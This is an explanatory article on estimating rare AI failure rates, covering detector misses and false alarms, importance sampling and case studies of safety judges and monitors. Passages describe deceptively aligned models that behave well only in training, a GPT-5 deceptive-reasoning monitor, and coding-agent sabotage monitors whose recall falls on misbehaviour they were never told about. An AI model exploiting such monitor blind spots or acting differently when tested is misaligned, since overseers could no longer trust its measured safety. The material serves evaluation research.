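# How detector errors and input distributions affect estimates of rare AI failures

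## What a low failure probability measures

A large language model takes text as input and writes text as output, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It usually picks each token at random, according to probabilities it calculates, so the same input can lead to different outputs. Developers train these models to avoid harmful outputs, such as usable instructions for making a poison gas. The training works well enough that the remaining failures are rare, and a small field of research tries to estimate whether they occur in, say, one output in ten thousand or one in a billion.

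To interpret a reported failure rate of one in a million, a reader needs to know what the developer counted and which inputs the model received during the count. Nobody can read millions of outputs carefully, so software does most of the counting, and it makes mistakes. The test inputs may also differ greatly from the ones people send. In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI warns that conversations showing signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking are so uncommon that small differences in how it measures them can change its estimates significantly.

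### True rate and flagged rate

Write $D$ for the input distribution, a rule that gives every possible input a probability, and $M(x)$ for the model's output on input $x$. A failure is an output that is in fact harmful or forbidden, whether or not anything flags it. A detector is whatever labels outputs as failures: a trained classifier, a second language model acting as judge, a keyword rule, a human rater. Let $F(M(x))$ equal 1 when the output is a failure, and let $C(M(x))$ equal 1 when the detector flags it. (Both may look at the input as well; the notation leaves that out.) That gives two probabilities:

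$$p = \Pr_{x \sim D}[F(M(x)) = 1] \qquad\qquad r = \Pr_{x \sim D}[C(M(x)) = 1]$$

Here $p$ is the true rate and $r$ is the flagged rate. Anyone who runs a model and counts flags is estimating $r$.

The expression for $r$ comes from *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, by Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They define low probability estimation as the task of estimating how likely a model's output is to have a yes-or-no property $C$ on a formally specified input distribution, even when such outputs are too rare for random sampling to find. Their problem statement does not include $F$, which is reasonable for a mathematical problem but leaves open how well $C$ matches the failure people are worried about.

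The distribution $D$ also needs a label. Test inputs come from the evaluation distribution, and inputs in real use come from the deployment distribution. A test estimates $r$ on the evaluation distribution, but most people want to know $p$ on the deployment distribution.

An invented table of counts shows how far apart $p$ and $r$ can be when the inputs are the same. A model has produced a million outputs, 100 of them failures:

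| | Failures | Harmless outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 998,900 | 998,910 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The detector's sensitivity $s$ is the share of failures it flags, here 90 out of 100, so its miss rate $1-s$ is 10%. Its false-positive rate $f$ is the share of harmless outputs it flags, here 1,000 out of 999,900, or about 0.1%. (Medical papers more often quote the specificity, which is $1-f$.) Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are failures, here 90 out of 1,090, or about 8%. Although this detector is decent by ordinary standards, the flagged rate is about 11 in 10,000 when the true rate is 1 in 10,000, because there are so many harmless outputs that flagging even a small share of them produces far more flags than the failures do.

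Many detectors give a score instead of a yes or no, so somebody has to pick a cut-off. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, had a small story-writing model continue the opening of a children's tale and scored the results with a toxicity classifier. With the cut-off at 5, the estimated probability of a toxic story was $4.39 \times 10^{-5}$, based on about a million directly sampled stories. With the same model, opening and classifier but the cut-off at 3, it was $2.89 \times 10^{-4}$, more than six times higher.

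A failure rate of one in a million could mean that every input has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a bad output, or that one input in a million always produces a bad output and the rest never do. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "elicitation probability" for the chance that one fixed input produces the behaviour when the model's output is sampled. The overall rate is the average of these probabilities over $D$. The mix of inputs makes no difference if the probabilities are all equal, but if a handful of inputs carry all the risk, the overall rate depends almost entirely on how often those inputs occur.

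A failure percentage in a safety evaluation depends on how many times each request is tried. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 plainly harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test set, and labelled the answers with that test set's own judge model. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most probable next token. When Angell and colleagues instead sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. Both figures are correct because the first is the share of requests that fail on a single standard attempt and the second is the share that fail at least once in 10,000 attempts.

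### Why small rates matter, and where sampling runs out

A model that writes a million outputs a day and fails at a rate of $10^{-6}$ produces one failure a day on average. The chance of at least one failure on a given day is about 63%, since some days have none and others have two or more. Liu and colleagues cite a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, the same rate would produce about 2,500 failures a day.

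Measuring such a rate by plain sampling takes a very large number of outputs. If the flagged rate is $r$, the chance that $n$ independent outputs contain no flags is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for $r$ gives roughly $3/n$. So a tester who has seen no flags in $n$ outputs can say, with 95% confidence, that the flagged rate is below $3/n$. A thousand unflagged outputs give a bound of 0.3%, and a bound of one in a million requires three million unflagged outputs.

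The $3/n$ rule has long been used in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) credits it to Hanley and recommends it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. The rule also appears in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to pooling the results of medical studies, alongside two questions for any trial that reports no harm: how thorough were the methods for detecting harm, and how many patients did the researchers follow, and for how long? The rule accounts for the number of patients but not for the thoroughness of detection, so a broken detector that never flags anything would still give a low bound if $n$ were large.

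The same rule limits how much testing can show about a detector's false-alarm rate. *The First Positive*, a paper on medical tests for very rare conditions, works through the example of a disease that affects one person in 250,000. If the test catches every case and never gives a false alarm, its precision is 100%. If it gives a false alarm for one healthy person in 13,000, precision drops to 4.9%. Lowering the sensitivity to 90% as well only reduces precision to 4.5%. Now suppose the test gives no false alarms on 13,000 healthy people. By the $3/n$ rule, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 3 in 13,000, which would make its precision about 1.7%. The test's alarms could therefore all be real or nearly all be false, even after 13,000 cases without a false alarm.

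A tester needs several hits to estimate a rate rather than just bound it. Liu and colleagues suggest about a million samples for an event with probability $10^{-5}$, which would yield about ten hits and an uncertainty of roughly a third of the estimate. With far fewer samples, the estimate is almost always zero. Wu and Hilton point out that a tester would get the same zero whether the true probability was $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$.

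### Two ways to go lower

The standard remedy is importance sampling: draw inputs from a second distribution $Q$ in which the event is common, then reweight each hit to undo the change. It rests on a one-line identity, where $D(x)$ and $Q(x)$ are the probabilities of input $x$ under each distribution:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[C(M(x)) = 1] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\left[\frac{D(x)}{Q(x)}\, C(M(x))\right]$$

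Suppose exactly one of a million equally likely inputs sets off the detector. Plain sampling would need millions of draws to find it. If $Q$ picks that input half the time, half of all draws are hits, each with weight $10^{-6} / 0.5 = 2 \times 10^{-6}$, and the average is close to the true rate of $10^{-6}$ after a few dozen draws. Choosing such a $Q$ requires knowing roughly where the bad input is. If $Q$ never draws some kind of input that sets off the detector, that kind adds nothing to the estimate. Because the same $C$ appears on both sides of the identity, importance sampling recovers the flagged rate, including the detector's mistakes.

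The method works on outputs as well as inputs. Angell and colleagues hold the request fixed and sample answers from a version of the model they altered to be less safe. They then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. They report estimates of probabilities around $10^{-4}$ from only 500 samples.

The other approach extrapolates from observed values. Jones and colleagues measure the elicitation probabilities of a few hundred or a thousand test queries, transform them so that the extreme values should lie near a straight line, and fit that line to the ten highest values. They then extend the line to forecast the highest elicitation probability among tens of thousands of untested queries.

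### A setting with neither kind of error

To test which estimation methods work, Wu and Hilton needed cases where they already knew the true probability. They used three very small language models, with one, two and four layers. Each model takes an input and outputs the single token it scores highest, so the same input always gives the same output. The event whose probability they estimate is that this token is a chosen target $t$, from a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens.

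The inputs come from eight artificial distributions. One produces strings of hexadecimal characters, another produces Python code fragments that end in a colon, and a third produces "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by random capitals and punctuation. All eight distributions draw the token at each position independently, so the "English" distribution produces common English words in no particular order. Importance sampling requires the probability $D(x)$ of an input, which is easy to compute because the tokens are independent.

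To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on $2^{32}$ random inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution and recorded how often each token was the model's top prediction. They then randomly picked 256 target tokens from those with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each estimation method was limited to $2^{16}$ (65,536) model calls. With that many calls, the expected number of hits from plain sampling is less than one for a token at the top of this range and almost zero for one at the bottom.

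Even here, the "ground truth" is estimated from a sample. At a probability of $10^{-5}$, the estimate rests on about 43,000 hits and is very accurate. At $10^{-9}$, it rests on about four, so it could easily be off by half. That error is tolerable when comparing methods whose own errors run to factors of ten, but estimating probabilities a thousand times smaller by brute force would take trillions of runs.

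Wu and Hilton's two importance-sampling methods, which search for inputs that make the target token more likely, came closest to the true values. A method that doesn't search came next. It records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and recombines the parts as if they were independent, which turns 65,536 observations into more than four billion synthetic ones. Plain sampling did worst. However, the methods often returned exactly zero, which Wu and Hilton's scoring formula cannot handle, so before scoring they adjusted every method's estimates using a correction fitted to the known answers. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that nobody could fit such a correction in deployment, where the true probability is unknown. They propose a score that stays finite at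 zero, and they find that the ranking of methods depends on whether the score penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

All of that concerns estimation error, the gap between an estimate of $r$ and $r$ itself, which is the only kind of error possible in this test bed. The detector compares one token with another and cannot get it wrong, so its sensitivity is 1, its false-positive rate is 0, and $r$ equals $p$ exactly. The inputs cannot mismatch either, because the test draws from the same table of token probabilities that defines the distribution, and the table isn't meant to represent an outside population of users. This is a good design for comparing estimators, since any error must come from the estimator, but the results don't show how large detector error and input mismatch are elsewhere.

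Wu and Hilton acknowledge that this is artificial. They note that a developer who feared one particular token could filter it out, and that the behaviours that worry people involve long outputs or actions in the world. But they add that the formal setting covers more than it seems to. For example, "the model writes buggy code" can be defined precisely as the event that GPT-4, when given the code and asked whether it contains bugs, gives a reply ending in YES.

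Defining the failure as GPT-4 saying YES makes the event precise, but the probability then excludes bugs that GPT-4 misses and includes sound code that it flags. ARC's earlier theoretical work called $C$ a "catastrophe detector" and took its accuracy for granted. More applied studies also measure what a detector flags rather than the failure itself. Angell and colleagues count an answer as harmful when their judge scores it at least 0.75 out of 1. Jones and colleagues use several checks for useful instructions about chlorine gas. One check looks for the word "bleach" in the output, so it would also flag a warning never to mix bleach with other cleaners.

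The estimate also depends on the distribution of inputs. Wu and Hilton suggest having another generative model write the inputs instead of sampling tokens independently. The probability is then well defined for the inputs that model generates, but data is needed to establish how closely they resemble people's requests. Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that the evaluation and deployment distributions are equal. In their experiments on dangerous chemicals and biological substances, the assumption holds by construction, because they had a variant of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rather than real users, write all the queries and then divided these into an "evaluation" set and a much larger "deployment" set.

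One use of these estimates does not need realistic inputs. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes a worry about deceptively aligned models, which would look for signs of whether they are in training or deployment and behave well only in training. To catch such a model, ARC suggests, a tester could build a distribution wide enough to give at least a small probability to every input the model might meet in deployment, and then estimate whether the model would ever do something catastrophic on it. The result would not predict how often failures happen in use, because the distribution would deliberately differ from real traffic. This use would need a stricter detector, since a model will do many odd things by accident across such a wide range of strange inputs. Wu and Hilton note that the definition of catastrophe would have to exclude anything a model could do by accident.

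## How missed failures and false alarms change a measured rate

Every flag falls on either a failure or a harmless output. Flagged failures make up a share $sp$ of all outputs, and false alarms a share $f(1-p)$. The flagged rate is the sum:

$$r = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

When failures are rare, $1-p$ is almost 1, so $r$ is close to $sp + f$. Misses multiply the true rate by a number below 1. False alarms add a nearly fixed amount, which stays even if the true rate falls to zero. With a true rate of $10^{-5}$, or one failure in 100,000 outputs, three detectors would give these results:

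| Sensitivity $s$ | False-positive rate $f$ | Flagged rate $r$ | $r$ divided by $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | $8 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0 | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | $10^{-4}$ | $1.08 \times 10^{-4}$ | 10.8 |

A detector that misses four in five failures makes the model look five times safer than it is. Flagging one harmless output in 10,000 makes the model look about eleven times more dangerous than it is, even though that false-positive rate would be excellent for most classifiers.

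Dividing the formula by $p$ gives $r/p = s + f(1-p)/p$, and only the second term depends on how rare the failures are. For the detector with $s = 0.8$ and $f = 10^{-4}$, the flagged rate is 0.81 times the true rate when one output in 100 is a failure, 1.8 times when one in 10,000 is, and about 101 times when one in a million is.

The two errors cancel when $f(1-p) = (1-s)p$. For $p = 10^{-5}$ and $s = 0.8$, this requires $f$ to be about $2 \times 10^{-6}$, or one false alarm in 500,000 harmless outputs. The flagged rate is too low if $f$ is below this value and too high if it is above. To show by the $3/n$ rule that a detector's false alarm rate is below this value, a tester would need to run it on 1.5 million outputs known to be harmless and get no flags.

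At higher rates, missed failures and false alarms can happen to cancel. According to a summary of OpenAI's GPT-5 system card by AEI, a think tank, a monitor for deceptive reasoning flagged 2.1% of the model's responses, with a precision of 81% and a recall (sensitivity) of 84%. The share of responses that are both deceptive and flagged equals both $r$ times the precision and $p$ times $s$, so the true rate would be $2.1\% \times 0.81 / 0.84$, or about 2.0%, almost the same as the flagged rate. If OpenAI measured the precision on a similar mix of responses, the false-positive rate was about 0.4%. With that $f$ and a true rate of $10^{-5}$, the flagged rate would be about 400 times the true rate.

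Whether false alarms are negligible therefore depends on $p$. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) uses the same formula for a judge that labelled 10.91% of answers as aligned with the state. The paper gives $f$ as 1.5% or less, treats it as negligible, and interprets the result as "at least 10.91%". That is reasonable because false alarms could account for at most 1.5 of the 10.91 percentage points, and most disagreements between the human raters and the judge were over cases the judge had missed. If the true rate were $10^{-5}$, an $f$ of 1.5% would produce a flagged rate of about 1.5%, or 1,500 times the true rate.

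The paper also points out that missed failures need not distort comparisons between models. If a detector has the same sensitivity $s$ on two models and both true rates are low, $s$ cancels from the ratio of the flagged rates, but the false alarm rate $f$ does not. With $s = 0.8$ and $f = 10^{-4}$, doubling the true rate from $10^{-5}$ to $2 \times 10^{-5}$ raises the flagged rate by 7%, from $1.08 \times 10^{-4}$ to $1.16 \times 10^{-4}$.

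### Do misses dominate when failures are rare?

A detector with a constant sensitivity $s$ of 0.8 and no false alarms understates the true rate by a fifth, whether that rate is one in a hundred or one in a billion. Multiplying the measured rate by $1/s$, here 1.25, corrects for this. The formula therefore doesn't in general support the common claim that missed failures outweigh sampling error, and do so more as failures get rarer.

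The bound after a test with no flags changes by the same factor. The $3/n$ rule caps the flagged rate, which is at least $sp$ whatever the false-positive rate, so with 95% confidence

$$p < \frac{3}{n\,s}$$

If a detector flags none of a thousand outputs, reducing its sensitivity from 1 to 0.2 raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.3% to 1.5%. If the true rate is $10^{-5}$, the small sample alone makes the bound 300 times the true rate, while the low sensitivity multiplies the bound by only five.

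In a larger test, that factor of five can make the tester's conclusion wrong. Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.2 flags none of three million outputs, and the tester reports that failures are rarer than one in a million. The correct upper bound is five in a million. If the true rate is three in a million, the tester had about a 17% chance of seeing no flags and making this false claim, although the method is supposed to keep that chance at 5% or less.

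The same thing happens when there are flags to count. If $p = 10^{-5}$, $s = 0.8$ and $f = 0$, two million outputs yield about 16 flags, give or take four, which is an uncertainty of $2 \times 10^{-6}$ in the rate. Misses lower the measured rate by the same amount. Sampling error exceeds this shortfall only below two million outputs. With 200 million outputs, the sampling error is ten times smaller, but the shortfall is unchanged.

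Many published rates leave out even the sampling error. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 166 rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail proportions, typically without confidence intervals.

Misses dominate when the sensitivity $s$ is unknown. If a tester knows only that $s$ is between 0.02 and 1, the bound is uncertain by a factor of 50, and a bigger test won't narrow that range. Misses also dominate when $s$ is close to zero. At $s = 0.001$, three million unflagged outputs show only that the true rate is below 0.1%, and at $s = 0$ they give no information about it. In a third case, probably more common than either, a developer measures $s$ carefully but on failures that are easier to recognise than the ones the model produces in use.

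### Uneven sensitivity

A detector's sensitivity is an average over different failures. Suppose 30% of a model's failures are blunt and the detector catches 95% of them, while the other 70% are subtle and it catches 5%. Then

$$s = 0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.7 \times 0.05 = 0.32$$

With a true rate of $10^{-5}$ and no false alarms, the flagged rate is $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$. A developer who validated the detector only on blunt failures would take $s$ to be 0.95 and estimate the true rate as $3.4 \times 10^{-6}$, a third of its real value. Reading the flagged outputs wouldn't reveal the mistake, because 89% of them would be blunt failures like the ones in the validation set.

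The detector's average sensitivity also changes when the mix of failures changes. Suppose the developer trains the model against the flagged outputs, which removes nine in ten of the blunt failures and none of the subtle ones. The flagged rate falls by 80%, but the true rate falls by only 27%, to $7.3 \times 10^{-6}$, and the sensitivity drops from 0.32 to about 0.09. Here failures do become both rarer and harder to detect, because the training removed only blunt failures, which the detector catches more often.

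There is some evidence that real detectors are weakest where a model's training is also weakest. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) tested seven monitors that screen for harmful requests, each set to a 1% false-positive rate. The monitors were 1.1 to 6.4 times as likely to catch a harmful request that the model refused as one that it answered.

Sensitivity also seems to vary by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language-model judges do better on explicit harm such as violence than on unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. It measures how consistently judges label the same material, without trusted labels, so its results can't be used to estimate $s$ for either category. Long conversations are also difficult to judge because signs of risk can be subtle or spread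 across several messages, as OpenAI notes in a post about recognising context in sensitive chats.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports one detector's sensitivity on several groups of failures. The detector is a monitor that reads transcripts of coding agents at work and rates the severity of each from 0 to 4. Human reviewers mainly look at transcripts rated 3 or 4, so the most important figure is how often the monitor gives at least a 3 to a transcript that deserves a 3.

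| Transcripts | Monitor's recall |
|---|---|
| Two test sets, OAI-repo-sabotage and BashArena | 100.0% and 99.1% |
| 21 real internal transcripts labelled severity 3 | 97.6% |
| 63 transcripts labelled as borderline severity 3 | 69% |
| Severity-3 transcripts, with their category cut from the monitor's instructions | under 50% |

The last row is OpenAI's estimate of how well the monitor would detect a kind of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to describe to it. About 95% of those transcripts still scored at least 2, and OpenAI says it is building further stages to pick up unusual cases with low scores. The correction factor $1/s$ ranges from 1 to more than 2 across the rows.

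The 97.6% also comes from only 21 transcripts. OpenAI ran the monitor ten times on each, which shows how much its verdicts vary from run to run but adds no new failures. Even if a detector catches all of 21 failures, its miss rate could still be as high as 14% by the $3/n$ rule. And if the transcripts were found using the monitor or an earlier version of it, the 97.6% is too high, because transcripts that no monitor flagged could not have entered the set.

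When OpenAI ran the monitor on new GPT-5.5 outputs from similar coding sessions, the monitor rated 0.01% of them severity 3 and none severity 4. If it missed half of the true severity-3 outputs, their actual rate would be 0.02%, ignoring false alarms. False alarms could matter more, since a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 could produce the entire 0.01%, and recall figures can't rule that out.

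### Published error rates for harm detectors

Several papers compare a harm detector with trusted labels. In *SARSteer* (2025), annotators labelled 500 responses from models that accept audio, without seeing the detector's verdicts. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) had two safety experts label 270 responses. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) collected at least three human judgments on each sampled piece of video and weighted the results to match the full population. *Safety-Flag* (2026) ran ready-made classifiers on benchmark items with existing labels, and *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) asked language models to judge single sentences.

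| Source and detector | Sensitivity | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| *SARSteer*, language-model judge | 0.98 | $f$ about 0.14 |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, automated judge | about 0.87 | $f$ about 0.13 |
| *Budgeted Safety Verification*, automatic labeller | 0.83 or 0.87 | precision 96% or 81% |
| *Safety-Flag*, Llama Guard 3 | 0.66 | – |
| *Safety-Flag*, ShieldGemma | 0.50 | – |
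| *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs*, several models | often above 0.85 to 0.95 | precision often below 30% |

The video labeller has two values for each measure because its reviewers could mark a clip as arguable. Counting arguable clips as harmful gives a sensitivity of 0.83 and a precision of 96%. Counting them as safe gives 0.87 and 81%. The definition of a failure therefore changes both measures even when the detector and the clips stay the same.

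Some values in the table differ from those in the papers. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* gives a "false negative rate" of 9.6%, which is 26 missed violations divided by all 270 responses. The miss rate should be calculated from the violations only. The paper's precision implies about 195 violations, so the miss rate is about 13%. Its false-positive rate of 3.7% also rises to about 13% when the 10 false alarms are divided by the roughly 75 harmless responses. *SARSteer* gives its false-negative rate as 3 in 500, but only 186 of the 500 responses were unsafe. The error in the miss rate is small in these samples because failures are common in them. It would be much larger if failures were rare. At $p = 10^{-5}$, a detector that never flagged anything would have a "false negative rate" of 0.001%, although its miss rate would be 100%.

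*SARSteer* treats its reported rates as upper bounds because its judge rarely misses failures, whereas *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* calls its rates "conservative lower bounds" because its judge produced more misses than false alarms. That was true in the labelled sample, where about 72% of responses were violations. But the judge's miss rate and false-positive rate are both near 13%, so its errors cancel when about half of responses are violations, and below that it overstates the rate. Its measured rate can therefore be an upper bound for a model that rarely fails.

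None of these detectors could measure a rate of $10^{-5}$ by counting flags. *SARSteer*'s annotators labelled 314 harmless responses, and even if the judge had flagged none of them, the $3/n$ rule would only have given an upper bound on $f$ of about 1%.

Raising the cut-off reduces false alarms but also lowers sensitivity. In one comparison in *ExpGuard* (2026), a paper on moderation in specialised fields, the classifier Aegis-Guard-D caught 77.1% of harmful items at a 5% false-positive rate but only 31.4% at a 1% rate. If one output in 100,000 were harmful, only about one flag in 3,200 would be correct even at the stricter setting.

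False alarms also accumulate when a tester tries the same request many times and counts it as a failure if any answer is flagged. If the false-positive rate $f$ is $10^{-4}$, 10,000 harmless answers have a 63% chance of producing at least one flag. Angell and colleagues' finding that 74.0% of requests drew a harmful answer within 10,000 attempts therefore relies on $f$ being well below $10^{-4}$. It may be that low, because plain refusals are easy to label, but this needs checking.

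*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives a reason to check for false alarms. Its labellers read 6,642 answers that a StrongREJECT judge had scored above 0.5 and found 1,437 of them harmful, a precision of 22%. They counted an answer as harmful if the model went along with the request, even if its instructions wouldn't have worked, so a demanding standard doesn't explain the low precision. The 22% may not apply to Angell and colleagues' results, because they used a stricter cut-off of 0.75 and many of the audited answers came from prompts designed to defeat the model's safeguards. The labellers read only flagged answers, so the audit doesn't measure how many failures the judge missed.

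*A Coin Flip for Safety* takes its title from a test in which four other judges did little better than chance on a selection of these answers, half harmful and half harmless. The StrongREJECT judge had already flagged every answer in the selection, so this was a harder test than ordinary outputs would be.

Errors in the trusted labels also distort the estimate of $s$. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) studies medical diagnosis models evaluated against labels written by a language model. If 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and the labeller recognises 90% of the ill and 95% of the healthy, it marks 90 ill patients and 45 healthy ones as ill. A good diagnosis model will classify most of those 45 as healthy, and the evaluation will count each of these correct answers as a miss. The paper reports that the estimated sensitivity in this setting can be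 off by as much as 0.37. The error grows as the condition gets rarer, because wrongly labelled healthy patients make up a larger share of the apparent misses.

### A production judge that caught about one in five

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, tested the automatic checks on a working product. They studied a chat agent that their company, Lumivate, runs to take food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. They simulated the customers with a script, in conversations of five to nine customer turns. A human analyst then read the full transcripts, including the agent's calls to other software, and recorded a fault as a pattern only if it kept recurring.

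In one batch, the automatic checks caught two of the nine patterns the analyst found, a recall of 22% (95% confidence interval 6% to 55%). In another batch, of 100 conversations, the checks flagged nothing, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects, a recall of 0% (interval 0% to 14%). The two batches have overlapping numbering, so they are probably not independent. Pooling patterns over all batches gives a recall of about 18%, which Zhang and colleagues offer only as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

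By the $3/n$ rule, 100 conversations without a flag imply a flagged rate below about 3%. That bound may be accurate, but the company could not learn anything from it about the 23 defects in those conversations.

The zero came mostly from how the company had connected its software. A language-model judge scored each conversation, but a separate gate that never used those scores decided whether the conversation passed. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate passed all 220. Someone who validated the judge alone could have found a respectable sensitivity, but the reported failure rate came from the gate.

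The 22% counts patterns rather than outputs, so it can't be used as $s$ in the formula. If a fault appears in ten conversations and the checks catch it in only one, the pattern still counts as caught. The script also favoured long, complicated orders, where the checks did worst, so recall on real orders would probably be higher. Most of the defects were ordinary faults, such as an item in the cart that the customer never ordered, rather than dangerous outputs.

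Human reviewers also missed defects. When two annotators independently read 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and they agreed on only 8. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the analyst's count is a minimum. Only one analyst reviewed the 100-conversation batch, so it may contain more than the 23 defects found, and the checks would have missed any others too.

### OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations

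In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how often people show signs of distress when using ChatGPT:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning, intent or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These rates measure what users write rather than model failures, but the same formula applies to the detector. In a footnote, OpenAI says that it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall, and compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, the same rate as the 0.01% of messages in the first row. The post gives no sensitivity or false-positive rate. If the 0.01% is the uncorrected share of messages flagged, one more false alarm per 20,000 messages would raise it to 0.015%. If the detector raised no false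 alarms but missed half the real cases, the true rate would be 0.02%.

False alarms can raise the shares of users more than the shares of messages. Suppose OpenAI counts a user if any of their messages in the week is flagged. Someone who sends 50 harmless messages, each with a one-in-100,000 chance of a false alarm, then has a 0.05% chance of being counted, which is most of the 0.07% in the first row. The two columns in the second row also use different definitions. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

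OpenAI reports relative changes in the model's own failures in these conversations, but no absolute rates. It estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut undesirable responses in real traffic by about 65% for mental-health emergencies and for self-harm, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. Misses cancel out of these comparisons if the detector catches the same share of bad responses before and after the update. A constant false-positive rate would hide part of the improvement: if the true rate fell from 10% to 2%, a detector with perfect sensitivity and an $f$ of 2% would show a fall of about 66% instead of 80%. If the update removed mostly obvious failures and left the subtle ones, the real improvement would be smaller than the reported one. Clinicians who rated the model's responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so estimates of the detector's miss and false-positive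 rates based on their labels would still be uncertain.

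## Judge errors in importance sampling and extrapolation

Importance sampling and extrapolation can estimate failure rates too low to measure by counting flags in ordinary outputs. Both still need a detector to label outputs, and for harmful text this is usually a language-model judge. They therefore estimate how often that judge would flag the model's outputs. A more efficient method estimates this flagged rate more precisely, but it does not reduce the difference between the flagged rate and the true failure rate.

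### One request at a time

Angell and colleagues estimate a separate flagged rate for each request. Write $x$ for the request and $y$ for an answer. $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model under test writes $y$, and $Q(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the altered, less safe model (the proposal model) writes it. $C(x,y)$ equals 1 when the judge flags the answer. They draw $k$ answers from the proposal model and calculate

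$$\hat r(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P(y_i \mid x)}{Q(y_i \mid x)}\; C(x, y_i)$$

A language model assigns a probability to each token, so a tester with access to both models can compute $P$ and $Q$ by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Suppose the judge flags 100 of 500 answers from the proposal model, and each of the 100 is 2,000 times less likely under the original model. The flagged answers' weights add up to 100/2,000 = 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimate of $10^{-4}$ for the rate of flagged answers under the original model. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would very likely have contained no flagged answers.

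The proposal model must not differ too much from the original, or a few answers with enormous weights will dominate the sum. Angell and colleagues prepared a range of candidates and used the judge to choose among them. Their criterion favours candidates that often write answers the judge flags and the original model might plausibly have written. They made the choice using 10% of the requests, then used the chosen model for all of them. The judge therefore labels the samples and also influences what kind of answer gets sampled. If it misses subtle failures, the criterion does not favour a proposal model for producing them.

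*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) separates the definition of the event from the signal that guides the search. The distinction is useful because a poor signal mostly wastes samples, while a poor definition changes the estimate however many samples the tester draws. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a framework borrowed from statistical physics, in which the same measurement can both define the event and guide the search. Liu and colleagues sample only from the original model, without a proposal model, and keep shifting samples towards unfinished texts whose internal activations suggest that the event is coming.

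### What the tests on five models showed

Before trying importance sampling, Angell and colleagues measured how often plain repeated sampling drew a flagged answer to the 313 StrongREJECT requests:

| Model | Requests flagged, single most probable answer | Requests flagged at least once in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
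| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last row suggests that false alarms don't explain most of the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. If every flag on Olmo-3-7B were a false alarm and the judge's false-positive rate were the same on every request, that rate would have to be about $2 \times 10^{-5}$ to flag 17.9% of requests at least once in 10,000 samples. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same rate would account for only 18 of the 74 percentage points. False alarms could account for more if Llama's harmless answers are harder to label than Olmo's, which they may be, since models differ in how much they write around a refusal.

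Angell and colleagues then drew 1,000 answers per request from the proposal model and compared the weighted estimates with brute-force estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples. Most of the paired estimates were close. They ran a similar comparison for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and hallucination (invented facts), with 20 leading questions for each trait. In this comparison, the judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and an answer counted if it scored at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence. They report that importance sampling matched brute force with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that the advantage was greatest for the rarest behaviours.

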